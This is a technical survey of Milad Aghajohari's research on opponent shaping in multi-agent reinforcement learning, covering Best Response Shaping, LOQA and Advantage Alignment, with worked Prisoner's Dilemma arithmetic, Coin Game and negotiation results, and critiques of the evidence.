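# Milad Aghajohari's research on opponent shaping and cooperation between learning agents

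## Why self-interested learners fail to cooperate, and Aghajohari's first answer (to April 2024)

Milad Aghajohari is a machine-learning researcher who studies how agents with partly conflicting goals can learn to cooperate and how to train language models to reason. His earlier papers were on other subjects. His publication list begins in 2021 with work on bidding games, in which two players bid each turn for the right to make the next move, and in 2022 he co-authored a paper that extended diffusion models, a family of image generators, to curved spaces such as spheres. His 2023 thesis at the Université de Montréal is titled *Differentiable Best Response Shaping*, and Aaron Courville, a professor there, has co-authored most of his work since. Mila, the Montreal institute for artificial intelligence where the two worked together, now lists him among its alumni. His homepage still gives Mila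 as his affiliation, but its latest news item is from December 2024, and neither page names a later employer.

Aghajohari's papers on cooperation start from a failure of reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to raise its return (the sum of its rewards over a game, usually with later rewards discounted). Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman players of Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and it works for teams with a common goal. But it does badly in many general-sum games, where the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. The hard cases are social dilemmas, in which each party does better by acting selfishly, yet all end up worse off than if all had cooperated. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two countries that both want a stable climate, though each would prefer that the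 other cut emissions.

### The dilemma in two games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The papers use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other does. In a single round, both players therefore defect and get −2 each, though they would get −1 each if both cooperated. The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma repeats the round and lets the players see earlier moves, so a player can respond to a defection. The simplest way to do this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

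Suppose each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it, so that a payoff of −1 in every round adds up to −10. Constant cooperation gets this total against tit-for-tat. Constant defection gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, for a total of −18. Against an opponent that always defects, constant cooperation gets −30 and constant defection gets −20. So cooperation does better only if the partner reciprocates. Tit-for-tat risks little by cooperating first, since it gets −21 against constant defection, only 1 point less than defecting from the start.

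A naive learner treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment and adjusts its policy to raise its own return against that player's current policy. The policy, the rule by which it picks actions, consists here of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Against a partner that looks only at the learner's last move, cooperating loses the learner 1 point immediately and gains it 2 points a round later if the partner cooperates when it would otherwise have defected. At a discount of 0.9, cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner is at least 56 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Two randomly initialised policies rarely respond that strongly, so both learners come to defect.

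Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, ran the experiment 50 times with exact gradients, so sampling noise can't explain the result. The learners ended at −1.98 per round, which is almost complete mutual defection. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, add that naive learning finds tit-for-tat if it starts close enough, which fits the arithmetic above.

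If each agent is trained to maximize the sum of both agents' rewards, it gains by cooperating no matter what the other does. With the payoffs above, the sum is −2 if both cooperate, −3 if one does and −4 if neither does. Such an agent has no reason to stop cooperating with a defector, who collects 0 every round and leaves it with −3. Cooijmans and colleagues worry that methods of this kind reach cooperation "for the wrong reasons", and they want cooperation only where self-interest warrants it. They and others in this field want reciprocity-based cooperation, in which an agent cooperates with those who cooperate and withdraws cooperation from those who defect.

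Cooperation is a single move in the Prisoner's Dilemma but takes many moves in the Coin Game. Aghajohari and colleagues used the version from *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), in which a red player and a blue player move around a 3×3 grid that always holds one coin, red or blue. Picking up any coin earns 1 point. If the coin has the other player's colour, the other player also loses 2. Two players who grab every coin they can average zero points, because for each coin, each player has an even chance of gaining 1 and a one-in-four chance of losing 2. Two players who leave each other's coins alone can earn about a third of a point per step. No move is labelled as cooperative, and the policies have to be neural networks with some memory instead of five numbers.

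### Shaping the other learner

For Foerster and colleagues the fault lay in the assumption that the other player stands still. Their algorithm, LOLA, introduced opponent shaping: choosing one's behaviour with regard to how it changes what the other agent learns to do. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the parameters of the two policies and V₁ for the first agent's expected return. A naive learner raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the opponent has taken one naive learning step. Since what the opponent learns depends on whom it plays, Δθ₂ is itself a function of θ₁, and the agent's update gains a second term:

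δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here δ and η are step sizes, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are derivatives with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The left-hand term is naive learning. In the right-hand term, ∇₂V₁ measures how the agent's return would change if the opponent's policy shifted, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the agent's policy would alter the opponent's learning. A policy that punishes defection teaches the opponent to cooperate, which raises the agent's return, so the right-hand term can move two learners towards tit-for-tat.

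It did so in 81% of runs, with an average of −1.06 per round. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were of their own colour. But LOLA needs the opponent's parameters, and it needs second derivatives, which are noisy when estimated from sampled games. When the agents had to infer the opponent's policy from its moves, the share of own-colour coins fell to around 60%. A LOLA agent also looks only one learning step ahead and assumes its opponent is a naive learner, which is wrong whenever two LOLA agents meet.

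LOLA has another weakness when agents use neural networks. Zhao and colleagues found that it turned two networks with different weights but identical behaviour into quite different policies, often moving towards unconditional defection. Their remedy, POLA, penalises each update by how much it changes the agent's behaviour rather than its weights, and assumes that the opponent updates in the same way. In the ideal version, agents that behave alike therefore learn alike. The practical version approximates this with many nested gradient steps, so each update requires a large number of simulated games and enough memory for all the inner steps.

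Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, avoided differentiating through the opponent's learning. Their method, M-FOS, treats each whole game as one step of a larger game. At each step, the player picks the policy to use next and receives that game's return as its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning can solve this larger game, and so shape an opponent over a hundred updates instead of one. M-FOS learned to reciprocate with a copy of itself, but to extort naive learners. William Press and Freeman Dyson had described extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma in 2012. The extortioner defects just often enough that cooperating remains the opponent's best choice, and takes most of the gains. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, point out that M-FOS needs separate policies for playing the game and for shaping,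 and that its results in the Coin Game were only preliminary.

Aghajohari's first paper in this line was Meta-Value Learning, with Tim Cooijmans as lead author. It scores a pair of policies x by their long-term prospects if learning continues from there:

V(x) = f(x) + γV(x′), where x′ = x + α∇V(x)

Here f(x) is the return of the present policies, γ discounts future stages of learning, and x′ is the pair of policies after the next update. Each agent climbs the gradient of its own V. Because V already includes the updates that V itself will cause, an agent no longer models its opponent as more naive than it is, and it also accounts for its own future learning. V appears on both sides of the equation, so a neural network has to approximate it. In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two such learners scored −1.05 per round against each other. Against a naive learner, the method scored −0.55 and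 the naive learner scored −2.00, no better than mutual defection. The network takes whole policies as input, which is manageable when a policy is five numbers but a major obstacle when it is a neural network. Cooijmans and colleagues call scalability the method's main weakness.

### Best Response Shaping

As far as Aghajohari and colleagues knew, this left POLA as the only method that reliably produced reciprocating agents in the Coin Game. They doubted that its few steps of look-ahead were enough, because an opponent that keeps optimising after those steps may find a way to exploit the agent.

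Best Response Shaping (BRS) skips the steps and goes to where they lead. A best response is the policy that earns the highest return against a given fixed policy. The training problem has two levels, with R₁ and R₂ for the returns of agent and opponent:

- θ₂* is the opponent policy that maximises expected R₂ against θ₁;
- θ₁** is the agent policy that maximises expected R₁ when the opponent always answers with θ₂*.

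In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, this should favour reciprocity. An agent that always cooperates gets −30, because the best response to it is to defect. An agent that always defects gets −20, because the best response is still to defect. An agent that plays tit-for-tat gets −10, because the best response is to cooperate.

Computing a new best response after every change to the agent would be too slow, so BRS trains one neural network, the "detective", to approximate the best response to whatever agent it faces. The detective trains against stored past versions of the agent, with a little random noise added to their parameters for variety. It gets a description of each agent's policy from simulated play. From the current state of the game, it simulates several short continuations for each action it could take. In each one, a stand-in opponent takes that action and then moves at random while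 the agent plays its real policy. In the Coin Game, these were 16 samples of four steps. The stand-in's average return for each action becomes an input to the detective. If taking the agent's coin tends to bring retaliation within those four steps, the average return for that action is lower.

Since the detective's choices depend on the agent's policy, the agent can learn from that dependence. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes actions more likely when good returns follow them. BRS adds a term for the opponent's actions:

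R₁ · Σₜ ( ∇₁ log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇₁ log π₂(bₜ | π₁, sₜ) )

The agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ, and the detective takes bₜ after examining the policy π₁. The left-hand part is the usual policy gradient, and the right-hand part changes the agent's policy so that the detective is more likely to take actions that raise the agent's return. LOLA differentiates through one step of the opponent's learning, whereas BRS differentiates through an estimate of the opponent's best response.

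The last ingredient is self-play, training the agent against a copy of itself, with the agent's own return as the objective. It looks like a technicality. But Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in a symmetric game the gradient of this objective is proportional to the gradient of the two players' *summed* return. Self-play of this kind is reward sharing under another name. (In a zero-sum game the term vanishes.)

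### Results in the Coin Game

BRS agents learned tit-for-tat in a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where an exhaustive search over the opponent's moves replaced the detective. For the main test, the Coin Game, Aghajohari and colleagues trained three BRS agents, and six POLA agents using the code that Zhao and colleagues had published. Always Cooperate, a fixed opponent that never takes the other player's coins, earns 0.34 against a copy of itself, which is the score for full cooperation.

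| | BRS | POLA |
|---|---|---|
| Return against itself | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Return against Always Defect | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Does a tree-search opponent cooperate fully? | Yes | No, it gains by defecting |

The comparison that matters most to the argument uses a tree-search opponent, which tries out many continuations against the agent before each move to approximate a best response. The search found nothing better than full cooperation against BRS, but against POLA it defected and earned more than it would have by cooperating. The test does suit BRS, which was trained against an approximate best response.

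POLA does better than BRS against Always Defect. An agent that never retaliated would get −0.31 against that opponent, so BRS avoids roughly two thirds of the loss and POLA nine tenths. Games between the two kinds of agent suggest that part of POLA's lead comes from being generally readier to defect. POLA agents opened with cooperation only 56% of the time, while BRS agents almost always did. POLA defected on a cooperating BRS agent 950 times, and BRS defected on the next turn in 84% of those cases. BRS defected on a cooperating POLA agent only 72 times, and POLA retaliated in 31% of them.

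POLA's average of 0.23 also combines two types of agent. Two of the six were exploiters that could not cooperate with themselves, and the other four cooperated but the tree search could exploit them. Zhao and colleagues had reported returns close to the cooperative maximum for POLA in the same game. Variation between training runs may explain the difference, and with six POLA agents and three BRS agents, it is hard to be sure how large BRS's advantage is.

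Khan and colleagues consider the Coin Game inadequate for studying extended interactions because simple strategies are enough to shape an opponent in it. In their experiments, an agent with no memory scored 5.44 points per episode against naive learners, who scored −4.17. It did at least as well as agents with memory. This criticism concerns the exploitation of naive learners more than reciprocity between trained agents, but a good result on a 3×3 grid is still only modest evidence about larger settings.

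### Where the cooperation comes from

Aghajohari and colleagues also trained agents without the self-play term. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents learned what the paper calls cynic tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies the opponent's last move. In the endless game with a discount of 0.9, the best response to this policy is still to cooperate throughout, so the cynic gets 0 in the opening round and −1 in each later round. Its discounted total is −9 and its opponent's is −12, whereas with plain tit-for-tat both would get −10. When two cynics meet, they defect forever and get −20 each. When the researchers used exact returns instead of sampled ones, the agents learned full extortion of the kind that M-FOS had found. In the Coin Game, agents trained without self-play did well at the tree search's expense, exploited Always Cooperate and failed to cooperate with themselves.

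Training against a best response teaches an agent to make cooperation worthwhile for its opponent. It gives the agent no reason to be fair in return, because an opponent that always responds rationally will accept considerable unfairness. The fairness in BRS comes from the self-play term, which amounts to the reward sharing that Aghajohari and colleagues rejected as a remedy on its own. It does less harm when paired with the detective, since an agent that cooperated blindly would immediately lose to the detective. But this is a weaker result than cooperation out of pure self-interest, which was the stated aim of Meta-Value Learning a year earlier. Two Meta-Value learners did reach −1.05 with each other without shared reward, presumably because neither would accept the other's extortion. But their policies consisted of only five numbers, and nobody had shown that the same pressure works at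 the scale of the Coin Game.

BRS handles only two players. Aghajohari and colleagues mention treating all the opponents in a larger game as a single combined detective, but they did not test this. They also caution that past versions of the agent may not be varied enough to train the detective in more complex games, although in the Coin Game BRS worked nearly as well, if less steadily, without storing past agents. The detective also takes a lot of computation because it is a second network to train, with simulated games at every step, for 48 hours on a high-end graphics processor. LOQA, which the same group presented in May 2024, was an attempt to get reciprocity with much less computation.

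## LOQA: shaping an opponent through its expected returns (May 2024)

LOLA and POLA predict what an opponent will learn by simulating some of its learning steps, and Best Response Shaping (BRS) trains a second network, the detective, to estimate where the learning would end. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) replaces both with a formula. Its method, Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness, assumes that an opponent favours the actions that bring it the highest expected return. The agent can then influence the opponent by changing those returns. The idea came from BRS, whose detective also chose its moves using simulated returns.

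They presented *Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness* in May 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their slides explain why they stopped simulating the opponent's learning steps. A small step captures too little of what the opponent will learn, a large one poorly predicts how a neural network will change, and differentiating through a step of any size takes a lot of computation.

### The model of the opponent

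A Q-value is the return an agent expects after taking a given action in a given state. LOQA turns the opponent's Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

π̂₂(b | s) = exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′)

Here b is one of the opponent's actions in state s, and the sum runs over all such actions. Actions with higher Q-values are more likely, but every action has a nonzero probability.

Suppose the opponent's Q-values are −4 for cooperating and −3 for defecting. The softmax then gives it a 0.73 probability of defecting. If the agent starts retaliating and this lowers the value of defecting to −5, the probability falls to 0.27. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the Q-values. The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs produce the initial gap of 1 point when the agent ignores the opponent's moves.

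The paper presents the softmax as a description of how the opponent picks its actions. In the slides, Aghajohari and colleagues treat it as an approximation to the policy the opponent will have after more training. The second interpretation is easier to defend, because a newly initialised network acts almost at random whatever its Q-values are, but training tends to move it towards actions with higher Q-values.

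### From a sampled game to a gradient

The opponent's Q-values depend on the agent's policy because the agent's later moves affect the opponent's later rewards. Ordinary policy-gradient training ignores this dependence by treating the opponent's policy π₂ as fixed, so the derivative of log π₂ with respect to the agent's parameters θ₁ is zero.

LOQA recovers the missing derivative from the games that the agents play anyway. If the opponent takes action bₜ at step t of a game that ends at step T, the estimate of its Q-value is the discounted sum of the rewards it went on to receive:

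Q̂₂(sₜ, bₜ) = Σₖ₌ₜ…T γᵏ⁻ᵗ r₂(k)

Here r₂(k) is the opponent's reward at step k, and γ is the discount. In principle this should be an average over many games that continue from the same state, but LOQA uses only the game just played. The softmax also needs values for the actions the opponent did not take. LOQA gets these from a neural network trained to predict the opponent's returns and treats them as constants.

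REINFORCE, the basic form of policy gradient, then gives the derivative of the estimate:

∇₁Q̂₂(sₜ, bₜ) = Σₖ₌ₜ₊₁…T γᵏ⁻ᵗ r₂(k) · Σₜ﹤ⱼ≤ₖ ∇₁ log π₁(aⱼ | sⱼ)

This pairs each of the opponent's later rewards with the agent's moves that could have affected it. The sums begin after step t because the players move at the same time, so the agent can't respond to bₜ until the next step. An estimate from a single game is noisy, and the softmax can magnify the noise. If cooperating is worth −4, a sampled return of −3 from defecting puts the probability of defecting at 0.73, while a lucky −1 puts it at 0.95. Plain REINFORCE did poorly for this reason, and the researchers used a lower-variance version of DiCE, a technique for writing such estimates so that standard software differentiates them correctly.

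Putting the modelled policy π̂₂ in place of the fixed one gives LOQA's update:

∇₁V₁ = E[ Σₜ A₁(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) · ∇₁( log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) + log π̂₂(bₜ | sₜ) ) ]

A₁ is the agent's advantage, which measures how much better the two players' moves at step t were for the agent than its average in that state. The term with log π₁ is the usual policy gradient, and the term with log π̂₂ shapes the opponent. The shaping term changes the agent's policy so that the opponent gets a higher return from moves that were good for the agent and a lower return from moves that were bad for the agent.

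Only Q̂₂ depends on θ₁, so the derivative of log π̂₂(bₜ | sₜ) is (1 − π̂₂(bₜ | sₜ)) times the derivative of Q̂₂(sₜ, bₜ). The shaping is therefore weak when the model gives the opponent's move a probability close to 1.

When the opponent defects on a cooperating agent, the agent's advantage is negative, so the shaping term lowers the opponent's return from defecting. The agent can do this only through its later moves, so it becomes more likely to defect after a defection. When the opponent cooperates, the same term makes the agent more likely to cooperate next. Early in training, the ordinary policy gradient favours defection in every state, so the shaping term has to outweigh it in the states where the opponent has just cooperated.

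LOQA needs about as much computation as ordinary policy-gradient training because it doesn't simulate inner learning steps or compute second derivatives. Because the games are symmetric, a single agent can train by self-play. In the Coin Game, the agent also plays against past versions of itself, drawn from a store that holds up to 10,000 and gains a new one every ten training steps.

### Results in the two standard games

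In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, Aghajohari and colleagues trained an agent defined by five probabilities of cooperating, in games of 50 rounds, for about 15 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. It learned something close to tit-for-tat, but its probabilities stopped short of 0 and 1. One of the two reasons they give is that the softmax always leaves the modelled opponent some chance of taking either action. With their discount of 0.96, an opponent that defects against perfect tit-for-tat gains 1 point and loses 1.92 in the next round. Despite this net loss of 0.92, the modelled opponent still defects 28% of the time.

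The other, more worrying reason is that once both players cooperate reliably, the training games contain hardly any defections. The agent then gets little practice at retaliating and becomes less likely to retaliate, so longer training can make it easier to exploit.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, had trouble reproducing the result. To include LOQA in a tournament of opponent-shaping methods, they required at least two of three training runs to match the published policy, which came from a single agent. One run matched with the settings in the LOQA paper and none matched with the released code, so they left LOQA out. The stopping point may explain some of the failures, since retaliation fades late in training and the LOQA paper gives the run length as 4,500 iterations in one place and 7,000 in another. Even so, these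 results are weak support for LOQA in the simplest game it was built for. Lee and colleagues did not check the Coin Game results.

Those results come from ten trained agents, whose policies were neural networks with memory. On the 3×3 grid, LOQA agents averaged about 0.3 points per step against each other, where full cooperation earns 0.35. Against Always Defect they averaged −0.05, compared with −0.03 for POLA. These scores suggest that LOQA agents cooperate with each other slightly less than BRS agents do and lose about half as much to a defector.

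LOQA also trains much faster than POLA and BRS. The main text reports two hours on one A100, compared with eight for POLA, and BRS had needed 48. The appendix reports 15 minutes for LOQA on the 3×3 grid, but those runs used batches of 512 games instead of 8,192 because the researchers wanted to train ten agents sooner. The discount factor also differs, at 0.7 in the main text and 0.96 in the appendix, which complicates repeating the experiment.

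When the researchers trained LOQA without self-play, the agents cooperated with each other somewhat less, but their overall performance was close to that of the full method. LOQA therefore depends on self-play far less than BRS did, so its cooperation comes closer to being self-interested. This is probably because two LOQA agents shape each other, so neither trains against an opponent that will accept any terms that leave it slightly better off. Removing the store of past agents also made LOQA less cooperative with itself and easier for a defector to exploit, though the method still worked.

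### Larger grids

The strongest evidence for LOQA comes from larger versions of the Coin Game. On a larger grid the coins are farther away, and an agent whose coin has been taken may need several moves to retaliate. An agent that explores at random seldom discovers how to do this. Aghajohari and colleagues trained three agents with each of LOQA, POLA and M-FOS on grids from 3×3 to 7×7.

Agents collect fewer coins per step when distances are longer, so the researchers multiplied each return by the maximum distance between a player and a coin, which is 2 moves on the 3×3 grid and 6 on the 7×7. An agent met their "strong" threshold if this normalised return was at least 0.2 against its training partner and at least −0.2 against Always Defect. These two conditions rule out agents that always defect and agents that always cooperate, respectively.

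| | LOQA | POLA and M-FOS |
|---|---|---|
| Largest grid on which all three runs met the strong threshold | 6×6 | At most 3×3 |
| Result on the 7×7 grid | Two of three runs met it | No run met it |
| Source of settings | Those for the 3×3 grid, with batches of 2,048 | Those in the methods' public code |

LOQA also reached each threshold at least ten times faster. POLA had up to ten hours for each run and LOQA had two.

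The threshold for "strong" performance is only moderate. On the 3×3 grid it corresponds to 0.1 points per step between partners, less than a third of what full cooperation earns. A run counted as soon as it first met the threshold, whether or not it stayed there. The researchers also chose the level knowing that LOQA did much better than the others on large grids. POLA and M-FOS might have done better with settings tuned for each grid, but no run of either method met the threshold on any grid above 3×3, so tuning would have to improve them a lot. The comparison did not include BRS.

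### Opponents that do not fit the model

Aghajohari and colleagues concede that LOQA can't shape an opponent that does not act on its Q-values. This matters little against an opponent that always defects, because retaliating is the right response even if it doesn't change the opponent's behavior. An opponent that learns very slowly is a harder case, because the agent may give up reward to punish it without any effect during the game. If an opponent answers each punishment with another, both can end up defecting.

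The experiments did not test such cases, because the agent trained only with other LOQA agents and was evaluated against opponents that had finished learning. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, make this point when they contrast LOQA with their own method, which is meant to shape varied opponents while they learn. The experiments so far show that LOQA can produce a policy that reciprocates, but it is still unknown whether LOQA can teach an unfamiliar learner to cooperate.

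The softmax also depends on the units of reward, a problem the paper does not discuss. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the Prisoner's Dilemma the same game, but the gap of 1 point becomes a gap of 10. The modelled opponent then defects more than 99.99% of the time, and whenever it does, the factor 1 − π̂₂ is close to zero and nearly removes the shaping signal. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues multiplied the Q-values by an adjustable constant β, which can correct for this.

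LOQA also needs to know the opponent's rewards. This is not a problem in self-play on a symmetric game. In other settings, the researchers suggest in the paper, the agent could learn its own estimate of the opponent's Q-values, but it would still have to see the opponent's rewards to do so. In the slides, they list unknown opponent rewards as an unsolved problem, along with games of more than two players and more complex environments. They acknowledge in both the paper and the slides that LOQA works only with discrete actions. A choice such as how much to bid or how far to cut emissions would need a different model.

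LOQA says less about how narrow its evaluation was. The large-grid results rest on three runs per method, and the main Coin Game comparison used only POLA, M-FOS, Always Cooperate and Always Defect as outside opponents. It did not include the tree search that Aghajohari and colleagues had used a month earlier to expose weaknesses in POLA. A search for the best response to LOQA agents could find weaknesses that training against other LOQA agents did not expose.

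## Advantage Alignment: a simpler rule, tested in larger games (June 2024 to 2026)

LOQA shapes an opponent by differentiating a noisy estimate of the opponent's returns, and it works only with discrete actions. Advantage Alignment, which the same group released in June 2024, works out that derivative in advance, leaving ordinary policy-gradient training with a modified advantage. Juan Duque and Aghajohari contributed equally to the paper, which Mila's page on Duque lists as an oral presentation at ICLR 2025.

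### The rule

Duque and colleagues assume that each agent learns to maximise its own expected return, and that the opponent takes action b in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ₂(s, b)). This is LOQA's softmax with a constant β that sets how strongly the opponent favours better actions.

Write A₁(t) and A₂(t) for the agent's and the opponent's advantages at step t. As in LOQA, the agent's gradient then contains a shaping term:

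E[ Σₜ γᵗ A₁(t) · ∇₁ log π̂₂(bₜ | sₜ) ]

The logarithm of the softmax is βQ₂(sₜ, bₜ) minus a normalising term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This term depends only on the state, and A₁ averages zero over the moves in a state, so their product averages zero too. That leaves β times the derivative of Q₂. The agent affects Q₂ through its later moves, and by the standard policy-gradient formula, a move at step k changes the opponent's return in proportion to A₂(k).

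Each A₁ therefore multiplies every later A₂. Collecting the terms that belong to the agent's move at step t gives the modified advantage:

A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · ( Σₖ﹤ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k) ) · A₂(t)

The sum in brackets measures how well the game has gone for the agent so far, with older steps counting for less. This discount does not quite follow from the derivation, which gives all past steps equal weight when every γ is kept. Duque and colleagues report using a variant that weights past steps equally and divides the sum by t + 1, because it worked better.

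Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for the opponent. An ordinary learner would cooperate less because its own advantage is negative. If the only previous round had an advantage of +2 for the agent, the sum is 1.8 and A* is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 1 = +1.12, so the agent cooperates more. If that round had an advantage of −2, A* is −2.12, so the agent cooperates even less than an ordinary learner would.

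The alignment term, the part of A* after the plus sign, has four cases:

| | Move is good for the opponent | Move is bad for the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Game has gone well for the agent** | More likely | Less likely |
| **Game has gone badly for the agent** | Less likely | More likely |

The agent needs a second network to estimate the opponent's advantages, but it no longer differentiates through the opponent's Q-values. PPO can use A* directly, in a version called Proximal Advantage Alignment. The rule also requires only the probability of the agent's own move, so it works with continuous actions, where LOQA's softmax would require an intractable integral. The rule takes little computation, which is one reason *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applied it to language models.

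In a 16-round Prisoner's Dilemma, ten training runs of Advantage Alignment produced policies close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, it scored slightly below LOQA. According to the version of the paper that Duque and colleagues submitted for review, Advantage Alignment agents averaged a reward of 0.28 per step against each other and −0.08 against Always Defect, compared with 0.30 and −0.05 for LOQA agents.

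The researchers also tested agents with some of the four cases removed. Without the two cases that apply when a game has gone well, agents averaged 0.00 against each other and played much like Always Defect. Without the two retaliation cases, which apply when a game has gone badly, agents averaged 0.13 against each other but still did almost as well as before against Always Defect, at −0.09. Ordinary policy gradients probably already teach an agent to defect against a defector. The retaliation cases seem to matter more for cooperation, perhaps because a partner has less reason to cooperate with an agent that does not retaliate.

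### What the theorems cover

Duque and colleagues prove three theorems. One is that LOQA's shaping term equals Advantage Alignment's multiplied by 1 − π̂₂, where π̂₂ is the estimated probability of the opponent's move. Advantage Alignment drops this factor, so its shaping signal does not fade when that probability is close to 1.

Another theorem shows that LOLA's update also multiplies the two players' advantages, though it pairs different time steps and weights them by how often each situation occurs. The theorem requires the gradients of the opponent's log-probabilities, over all states and actions, to be orthonormal, meaning at right angles to each other and of length 1. No real policy can satisfy this exactly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, any change that makes cooperation more likely makes defection less likely, so the two gradients point in opposite directions. The theorem therefore shows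 that the methods closely resemble each other, but not that they are equivalent in practice.

The remaining theorem is that Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria, pairs of policies in which neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. At an equilibrium, all the actions a player uses are equally good for it, so their advantages are zero, and so is the alignment term.

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the rule doesn't push two agents that always defect towards cooperation. Agents can still escape if they occasionally cooperate by chance. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, a chance cooperation between two near-constant defectors gives the other player an advantage of about +2. That player loses 1 point by cooperating in return, but at β = 1 and γ = 0.9 the alignment term adds 3.24 in favour of doing so. Chance cooperation is rare when both players nearly always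 defect, so learning from it could be slow.

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, propose another reason why agents avoid mutual defection. While a policy improves, the network that estimates its returns lags behind and underestimates them. Recent moves then look better than average, so the sum of past advantages tends to be positive, and the agent favours moves that help others. If this bias is large enough, the update matches training on summed rewards. The bias fades as the estimates catch up.

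They derive this bias but do not test what happens without it. The argument also depends on returns rising. When two learners drift into mutual defection, their returns fall, and the same lag would make the past look worse than average and push them away from cooperation.

The proof that the rule preserves equilibria also has a gap. It uses each player's advantage averaged over the other player's possible moves, whereas the update uses the advantage of both players' moves together. The difference matters when players randomise. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If each swerves half the time, swerving and going straight both earn 2 on average, so neither driver can gain by changing. Repeating this every round is an equilibrium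 of the repeated game.

However, the advantages of individual rounds are not zero. A round's advantage for the agent is +1 or +2 if the other driver swerved, and −1 or −2 if the other went straight. The agent's swerving benefits the other driver, so if the agent's policy can depend on the previous round, the alignment term pushes it to swerve after the other driver has swerved and to go straight after the other has gone straight. These pushes cancel only if the policy ignores the past. A push towards reciprocity may be welcome, but it moves the agents away from an equilibrium. The proof is sound for equilibria in which neither player randomises.

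### Bargaining with continuous offers

Duque and colleagues used the Negotiation Game to test the method with continuous actions. In the original game, two players with private valuations take turns proposing how to divide some items, and get nothing if they fail to agree. Duque and colleagues made the valuations public, because Advantage Alignment learns from the opponent's rewards and would otherwise have had an unfair edge. They also replaced the alternating proposals with a single simultaneous bid from 0 to 5 on each item, repeated over many rounds. A player who values an item at v and bids p against a bid of q receives pv / max(5, p + q).

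Each item is worth 5 points to one player and 1 to the other. If both bid 5, they split the item and get 3 points in total. If only the player who values it more bids, that player gets 5 points. But each player is tempted to bid high on everything because a higher bid always raises their own share. The researchers compared Advantage Alignment with ordinary PPO and with PPO trained on the sum of both players' rewards. On the paper's scale, two players who always cooperate get 0.50 each, and two who always defect get 0.30 each.

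| | Advantage Alignment | PPO | PPO with summed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return against itself | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Return against Always Defect | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| What Always Defect earns against it | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

PPO learned to bid high on everything. PPO with summed rewards cooperated a little, but a defector could get 0.41 against it, more than its agents earned when playing each other. Advantage Alignment nearly removed the incentive to defect, since a defector got 0.34 against it and a second Advantage Alignment agent got 0.35. But Duque and colleagues overstate the result when they say that their agents solve the dilemma, because the agents' gain over mutual defection was only a quarter of what full cooperation would have given. In the sample games, the agents defected at first and moved towards cooperation over several rounds.

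Training was also unstable, so the researchers could not use the final policies. They instead used the policies from the point in training when the agent and its opponent had achieved their best return. They suspect that the instability begins when bids cluster at the maximum of 5. The result shows that training passes through partly cooperative policies, but not that it converges to them.

### Seven agents and a shared food supply

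Commons Harvest Open belongs to Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for groups of learning agents. Seven agents pick apples from six bushes and earn 1 point per apple. An apple is more likely to grow back if other apples remain nearby, and it never grows back if none do. Each agent sees only its surroundings, as raw pixels, and can zap other agents. Duque and colleagues used Proximal Advantage Alignment with a transformer, a type of neural network that can draw on past observations. Each training run lasted 24 hours on one graphics processor.

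With more than two players, the rule replaces A₂ with the sum of all the other players' advantages. It still adds the agent's past advantages into a single total, which does not record who caused them. If one player strips a bush, the alignment term favours moves that hurt the other players as a group. The network could still learn to single out that player, but the rule gives it no direct signal to do so.

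In the evaluation, five copies of the trained agent played with two exploiters, which harvest greedily. The score is the average return of the five copies, on a scale where random play gets 0.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | 1.63 |
| PPO | 0.94 |
| Actor-critic, prosocial version | 0.94 |
| V-MPO | 0.89 |
| Actor-critic | 0.83 |
| OPRE | 0.81 |
| OPRE, prosocial version | 0.52 |
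| PPO with summed rewards | 0.39 |

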